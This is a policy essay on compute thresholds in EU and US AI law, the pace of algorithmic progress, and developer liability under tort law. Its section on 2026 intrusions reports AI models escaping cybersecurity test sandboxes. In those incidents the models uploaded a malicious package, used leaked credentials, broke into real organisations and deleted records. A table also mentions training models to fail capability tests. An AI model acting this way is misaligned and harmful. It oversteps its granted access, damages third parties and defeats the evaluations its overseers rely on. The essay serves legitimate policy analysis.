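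The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has probably grown several times over since mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten such models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections cover only notable models and count a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

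*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. They then assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

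Developers would have to release about 20 models a year above the European threshold for the total to grow from 33 in mid-2025 to 103 by the end of 2028. That now looks likely to be an underestimate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Both forecasts count models whether or not a particular law covers them. Some are available only in China, for example, so the AI Act doesn't apply to them.

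European duties apply to each model, so the AI Office's workload rises with the number of models. American audits cover developers, not individual models, so a company that releases five frontier models in a year would still need only one compliance audit. Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in 17 months, so the American threshold should come to cover ordinary commercial models not long after the European one. France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities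 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that would move with the largest training run. They expected a threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer might not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on a competitor's run that could still be secret. A model could also stop being covered just because someone trained another with more compute.

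### Checking a developer's figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed training runs. A government could still learn a good deal from ordinary business records.

A company's chip purchases limit how much training it can have done on its own hardware. With 5,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a company would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator could rule out that it secretly completed a run of that size last spring. The method doesn't work for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates from reported power use that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 17 days, so a regulator couldn't tell from the company's chip purchases whether it had trained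 such a model.

Chip records also have to cover more than the well-known developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to companies that may rent it out.

Cloud records are more informative because they show who used the chips and for how long. The 70-day run in the earlier example would appear on the bill as 84 million chip-hours. If the developer had reported 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the American threshold, a regulator could ask it to explain the discrepancy. The developer would have to show that its chips ran at only 26 percent of their peak speed, or that it used a third of the hours for something else, such as serving customers. Its own logs, if genuine, should show whether either explanation is true. SB 1047 would have made these records easier to use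 by requiring cluster owners to identify their largest customers.

A developer could try to hide a training run by dividing it among several cloud companies and subsidiaries, so a regulator would need to combine their records. Companies that own their data centers have no outside supplier whose bills an inspector could check. The inspector would have to rely on power use, internal job logs and interviews, or on the tamper-evident logs that Brundage and colleagues propose for their highest level of audit.

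The regulator can also compare a reported figure with the number of parameters and tokens, which the developer has less reason to falsify if it gave those numbers to engineers or investors for other purposes. Benchmark scores are a last resort, because compute estimates based on them are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such an estimate might reveal that a developer reported a tenth of its true compute, but not that it reported 9 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁶.

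## How well training compute indicates danger

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found that none of the policies then using these figures justified choosing them over a larger or smaller number. Supporters mostly defend compute thresholds as an easy way to decide which models to examine.

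### The case for a compute threshold

The argument for compute thresholds starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen). More compute lowers the loss, and models with lower loss are usually more capable. A more capable model can do more harm, either because attackers can use it for more or because more people depend on it. Developers can estimate the compute before training, so a government can require precautions before the model exists. Training above the threshold is also expensive, so the duties apply only to a few rich companies.

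Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the strongest version of this argument, partly because they claim so little for compute. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because each link in the chain from compute to loss to capability to harm is imperfect. They would use a threshold only as a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The EU already regulates online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users must assess its systemic risks, although having many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

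The most serious objections to a compute threshold concern dangerous models that fall below it, because people outside the company may never examine them. When a harmless model falls above the threshold, the developer only has to run some unnecessary tests.

### Whether more compute means more capability

Hooker objects that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

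These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests, and newer models benefit from better data and methods. Hooker's examples are also compatible with Heim and Koessler's view, since they claim only that a developer using the same methods can't cut compute without losing capability.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern has become less reliable. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly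 equal losses after pretraining, the main training run on text. Yet o3's capability score was 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added only about 1 percent to the total. That advice is now outdated, and the EU and American rules sensibly count compute used for reinforcement learning too.

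Hooker's argument is stronger for specific dangers. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. A regulator can't tell from a model's training compute whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, but the regulator can still use that figure to choose which models to test.

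More capability doesn't always mean more danger. Hooker notes that under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. This would be a strong objection to using compute to decide which models to ban, but it is a weaker objection to using compute to decide which models to examine, because someone still has to check that the safety training works.

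### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose the requirement falls threefold a year, and a developer first reaches some dangerous capability with 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027. After t years, another developer would need

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP

If the training compute needed for this capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years. New models with this capability would fall below the American threshold almost at once, and below the European one from about March 2029. The cost would fall even faster, because chips also deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. If the first training run cost $50 million, one in March 2029 would cost about $2 million, which many more companies and some criminals could afford.

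As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary commercial models. It can become too strict for new models while also being too lax about older capabilities, which developers can now reach with compute below the threshold.

Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. It also discusses small experiments that implied 2.23-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That last estimate is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it measures training only indirectly.

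The fastest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, the author identified the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The 60-fold figure is a subjectively weighted average. In replies on the LessWrong version, the author preferred the median, which outliers affect less, and pointed to levels where the fall was 16- to 26-fold.

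| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Small-scale experiments | 34 months |
| 3-fold | Prices of running open-weight models | 25 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 20 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

Tenfold is the most reasonable single figure, because Epoch AI weighed several kinds of evidence and tried to include all training compute. The figure is still a judgment, and its author admits it might change from day to day. Methods like MIRI's often fit a line to a handful of models, and Epoch AI found that this has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

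Most of the gain may come from better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and some improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment that replaced an older design with the Transformer, which current language models use. The switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Companies with little compute would benefit less from such improvements, which gives some support to thresholds.

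Progress may have accelerated since these estimates were made. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so this isn't a sevenfold gain in efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster pace may not last.

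### Distillation, biological models and computation at run time

Distilling a large model into a smaller one can cut compute much faster than general progress does. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distill a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. DistilBERT was a small model with a narrow range of uses, so the saving may be smaller for frontier models.

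The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models. A distilled version of one of these models would probably fall outside the framework if its training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the developer was already regulated. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from other covered models. This is a better rule, though it may be hard to enforce against an outsider who distills a model by collecting its answers through ordinary customer accounts.

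Specialized biological models pose a different problem because some have never needed much compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that biological design tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. They doubted that a compute threshold would suit such tools, because data quality matters more and many laboratories could reach any useful threshold. Hooker found that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used six times the threshold of 10²³ operations that President Biden's order set for biological models, but did not appear clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Developers could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

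These findings date from 2024, but the main American laws still don't cover narrow biological models. The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained on broad data for general use, so it would exclude a narrow biological model even above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, a Treasury rule restricting investment in Chinese AI companies has a lower threshold for biological models, 10²⁴.

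Users can also get more from a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or search for information. Hooker cites estimates that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

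Heim and Koessler doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. Run-time computation also costs money on every use, which limits how many people can afford the best results, but this protection is shrinking. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

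Training compute is therefore a better guide to where a capability will first appear than to who will have it later. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study that found the largest past advances in AI methods needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If this continues, dangerous new capabilities should usually appear first at companies above the threshold, which gives governments some warning before others can copy those capabilities.

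### Why the FRONTIER Act's threshold can only rise

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act gives no reason for letting officials raise the Act's thresholds but never lower them. Its drafters most likely wanted to stop an agency from expanding its own authority, and expected that as computing got cheaper, the Act would cover companies that Congress never meant to regulate.

There are good arguments for this approach. Developers plan large training runs long in advance and need to know which rules will apply. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may learn that models just above a threshold are safe, or that society has adapted to them, either of which would justify raising it. If the threshold stayed the same, an agency could waste its few experts' time on routine models.

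But the bill also requires the under secretary to choose the threshold that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the threshold. At Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in the two years between the bill's required reviews. If the under secretary found that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP had become dangerous, he or she could not cover them until Congress acted.

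The risk to small companies is also limited, because the bill's most expensive duties depend on revenue and spending as well as compute. Lowering the compute threshold alone would mostly require more developers to report incidents and publish a report with each new model. Congress could allow a lower threshold after a public finding of danger and a year's notice, so developers can prepare. In California, the Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether SB 53's definition of a frontier model is still accurate, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

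### Alternatives to compute

Other thresholds would catch some of the models that compute misses, but each has gaps of its own.

| Threshold based on | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new models, before training ends | Efficient, distilled and narrow biological models | Stop training just below the threshold, or distill |
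| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail them |
| Pretraining loss | Efficient models as well as large ones | Gains from reinforcement learning and run-time computation | Shift effort into reinforcement learning |
| Research spending | Companies that build many efficient models | Small teams that copy or modify other people's models | Classify AI work as something else, or have a partner pay for it |
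| The company as a whole | Internal models, small models and combinations of models | Small independent developers | Move risky work to a separate company |

Capability tests are a closer measure of danger than training compute, but regulators can get the results only during or after training. Heim and Koessler also point out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence. They would therefore test models that have already crossed a compute threshold. This is reasonable for large general-purpose models, but it would miss a biological tool that never reaches the threshold.

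Loss has recently attracted interest as a compromise. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a possible standard in which each company would set a limit on loss and commit not to cross it until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because it takes account of better methods. But a loss threshold would treat GPT-4o and o3 as equals, and it would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so regulators would need a shared set of secret test data before they could compare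 companies.

Another option is "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference model. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP using methods eight times as efficient would count as 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler advised against using this in regulation because there was no agreed way to measure the multiplier. Hooker would instead rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent each year. This would keep the workload predictable, but the share of models that are dangerous might not stay at 5 to 10 percent, and companies could lower their rank by releasing many trivial models.

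A spending threshold doesn't become outdated when training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act's definition is fairly hard to avoid through accounting, since it counts AI development costs however a company reports them. It also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the limit could cross it by hiring more safety staff. However, the bill applies its spending tests only to companies that have also trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover a company that spent $5 billion on very efficient models below that level.

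In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to get developers talking to the government, but thought they would probably fail as a basis for costly regulation. In 2025 Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company as a whole instead. A covered company's duties could then extend to its distilled models, its internal research and groups of models working together, however much compute each used.

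The law would still need a way to choose which companies it covers, and it could include any company with either high spending or high compute. That would cover both an efficient company that spends billions and a company that trains one enormous model cheaply. It would not cover a small group that distilled a dangerous model for $2 million.

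## When an AI developer must pay for harm

A model below every compute and spending threshold can still hurt someone, and the victim can sue under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. State judges make most American tort law case by case, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. The main dispute is over which of three liability rules should apply.

### What a victim must prove

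In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies owe a general duty not to carelessly cause physical injury or property damage to anyone they foreseeably put at risk. The duty is much narrower for emotional harm and purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the customer probably has no claim against the developer.

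Causation can also be hard to prove. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have led the developer to fix the fault or hold back the model.

Under product liability, the victim must prove that the developer supplied a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the design or the warnings. Some courts judge a design by what ordinary users expect, which can make a careful developer liable. Others ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to the test for negligence. The law is also unsettled on whether software is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

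Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, doesn't require a defect or carelessness. The victim must prove that the activity counts as abnormally dangerous and that its characteristic danger caused the harm. When deciding whether an activity counts, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, and how valuable and common the activity is. They rarely add new activities to this category. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI if they consider it socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

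### How the rules change a developer's precautions

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost, or burden, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. (In the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk, B stood for benefits.) Juries rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction just asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

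Ramakrishnan illustrates the formula with the example of a developer that faces a 2 percent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns compare each program with the next cheapest option.

| Program | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
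| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step is worth its cost, so reasonable care requires the comprehensive program. Under a negligence rule, a developer that adopts the program owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. Under strict liability, its expected damages would be 0.1 percent of $200 billion, or $200 million, assuming it could pay.

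Both rules therefore give the developer a reason to buy the comprehensive program, but strict liability also makes it reconsider releasing the model. If the release would earn $150 million after safety costs but cause $200 million in expected harm, the developer would go ahead under negligence and cancel under strict liability. Canceling would be right if nobody else benefited. But if hospitals and researchers would gain another $500 million that they don't pay for, society would lose $650 million in benefits to avoid the $200 million in expected harm. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely because courts can take such benefits into account.

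Product liability mostly encourages developers to improve the version they sell and the warnings that come with it. It gives them less reason to be careful with models they use only internally.

### The intrusions of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident.

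According to Anthropic, the same outside partner built all four tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that customers encounter.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
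- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

A victim would have good evidence that Anthropic was careless. Suppose a $5,000 check that a test machine couldn't reach the internet would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $5 million intrusion. The expected loss is $50,000, ten times the cost of the check. These figures are invented, but Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It had also described milder forms of the same reckless behavior in earlier reports, so it would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable. Anthropic could blame the partner that built the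 tests, although that might only divide the responsibility. It could also point out that its audits before release found no sign of misalignment this severe.

The harder question is whether tort law covers the victims' losses. A company whose records the model deleted can argue that the deletion was property damage. The security company may have lost only the time and money it spent investigating. Ramakrishnan discusses a nearly identical case, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy, and suggests that courts borrow from computer-crime law to create a new duty of care.

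Negligence fits these incidents better than product liability or strict liability. Product liability fits badly because Anthropic was testing the models, not supplying them to the victims. Strict liability is more plausible, since few companies test software that can hack, and an escape can harm strangers. But courts are more likely to apply it when care cannot remove most of the danger, and cheap isolation apparently would have done so here. The victims could answer that isolation sometimes fails. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

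### When a criminal misuses the model

If a criminal had directed the same attack through a customer account, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts usually accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have published warnings and records of misuse, which makes it hard for them to claim that they could not have foreseen it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse.

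A court could still limit a developer's liability on policy grounds. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states have taken very different approaches to suits against gun manufacturers over mass shootings, and expect similar disagreement over AI. The victim would also have to show that the model made a difference, but someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI.

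Product liability would fit this case better than it fits the test incidents, because the developer had sold access to the model. The victim could argue that weak safeguards were a design defect. A strict liability claim would be harder to win, since courts usually don't apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That rule is harder to apply to a hosted model, because the developer still runs the model and can cut off the customer.

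### When someone modifies open weights

If the criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards with extra training and runs it on rented chips, the victim could claim that publishing the weights was itself careless. A jury would have to weigh the benefits of openness against the foreseeable chance that someone would do this. Product liability may not apply because the developer gave the weights away, and the developer could also argue that the criminal had changed the product.

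Ramakrishnan warns that developers may face less liability for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the model, even though publishing is riskier. A developer that hosts its model can log how people use it, and a victim's lawyer may later obtain those logs. A developer that publishes the weights has no such logs, so victims will find it harder to prove that the model played any part in an attack. Strict liability would not remove this bad incentive. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury may find the release itself unreasonable.

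### Lawsuits and rulings so far

Most early suits concern chatbots and their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let most of the case proceed and was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product. This is the most important American ruling so far, but it doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related suits, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

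| Case | Filed | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide after OpenAI rushed its safety tests |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | ChatGPT supported the delusions of a man who then killed his mother |
| Florida's attorney general v. OpenAI | June 2026 | ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged suicide |
| Nonprofit LASST v. OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke California's hacking law |
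| California's attorney general v. OpenAI | November 2026 | OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous agents carelessly |

Plaintiffs often combine several legal theories because nobody knows which one courts will accept. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists six claims, including negligence, two kinds of strict product liability and negligent entrustment (carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it). According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's complaint combines negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance and consumer-protection claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

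In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release its model a day before a Google product. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. The two sides therefore disagree about the quality of the tests, as one would expect in a negligence case.

The Hugging Face intrusion led to the first suits over agents that escaped a test. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST relies mainly on a computer-crime statute that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a system or causes someone to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely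 without merit".

LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability just by blaming its agents. But LASST must still prove the rest of its case, and it may struggle to prove the "knowingly" element because the agents used a previously unknown security flaw.

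California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided some of these problems by suing OpenAI for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. The state doesn't have to show that it suffered the damage itself. Bonta wants a court to order safer practices and make the company give up money it earned from the riskiest parts of its business (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that other developers share.

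Soon after the intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI, without filing a lawsuit, for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

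The directive would do little for the companies in the hard case, because only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to personal property or loss of personal data. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it may still cover an open-weight model that a company releases as part of its business.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

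The test incidents revived interest in the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, said in an October interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in protection for people and businesses harmed by developers' experiments. The revised directive leaves those gaps mostly open because a hacked company is neither a consumer nor an individual.

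### Weil's case for strict liability

Law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger. Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask how carefully someone did something but rarely whether they should have done it. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects a court to check whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

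AI safety is still an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Weil thinks the developer knows more about that danger than any regulator does, and that strict liability would make the developer use that knowledge. If the benefits of a release are much larger than the expected damages, the developer can go ahead and pass the cost on to customers; otherwise, it should wait.

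Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of negligence. Courts have held that selling a product can itself be negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company could be negligent for marketing a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A jury would probably be unimpressed if a developer released a model knowing it might behave dangerously and then said the behavior was impossible to prevent. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense.

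Weil also argues that victims will struggle to prove that a missed test caused their injury, because nobody can trace the cause through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof in such cases. Some courts let the jury infer that a company's carelessness caused an accident if it increased the chance of that kind of accident. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. That would help the victims of the test incidents if the law recognized their kind of loss.

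Ramakrishnan has the better argument about flagrant cases, where a sympathetic jury can easily find fault. Weil's argument is stronger when a developer followed good practice and disclosed a small remaining risk but was unlucky, because a jury could reasonably find that developer careful, and the victims would bear the loss. Weil accepts that liability works poorly for diffuse harms such as election interference, where no single person has a claim.

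### The model bill and other proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would put Weil's main idea into law. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. A developer that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run would be liable for catastrophic harm however careful it was. The bill defines that harm as any of the following:

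- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which requires a single incident, the bill would count deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of a developer's models. However, the first victims' families might have to wait until enough people had died to reach the limit, and then prove the other deaths as well as their own relative's. The 2026 test intrusions would not qualify unless they had seriously disrupted infrastructure.

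Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount, and could then recover a share from the others. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from the act, though victims could still sue them under other laws. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift their liability to those businesses.

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or modified versions of it for five years after release. The wording is unclear about whether these limits replace the general rule for open-weight models or add to it.

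Supporters of open-weight models object that a developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw a model once others have copied it. The developer would be liable for five years for what strangers did with the model, so a cautious company might stop publishing weights. Universities and small businesses would then lose models that they can study and run privately. They might turn to Chinese models, and an American court could hardly force those models' developers to pay for harm.

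This is a serious objection to strict liability, but a weaker one to negligence. Because nobody can recall the weights once they are published, developers have good reason to take more care before publishing them. Under negligence, a developer could defend the release by showing that it had tested modified versions and that the public benefits justified the remaining risk.

Other bills are less sweeping. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability. California already lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The published outline of the SAFE AI Act includes civil penalties, which a developer owes for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. Unlike damages, penalties don't normally go to victims.

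### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can make developers less willing to look for dangers. If a model hurts someone, a company that tested it has more records to hand over than one that didn't. The victim can use those records to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew it. Knowing about the danger can also expose the company to punitive damages.

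Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw, and the flaw, if nobody fixes it, has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million and a complete repair costs $20 million, so the expected cost of testing and repairing is $3 million. Society gains from the test. But if victims could win only one case in five without the company's own records, a company that didn't test would expect to pay $2 million in damages, which is $1 million less than the expected cost of testing and repairing.

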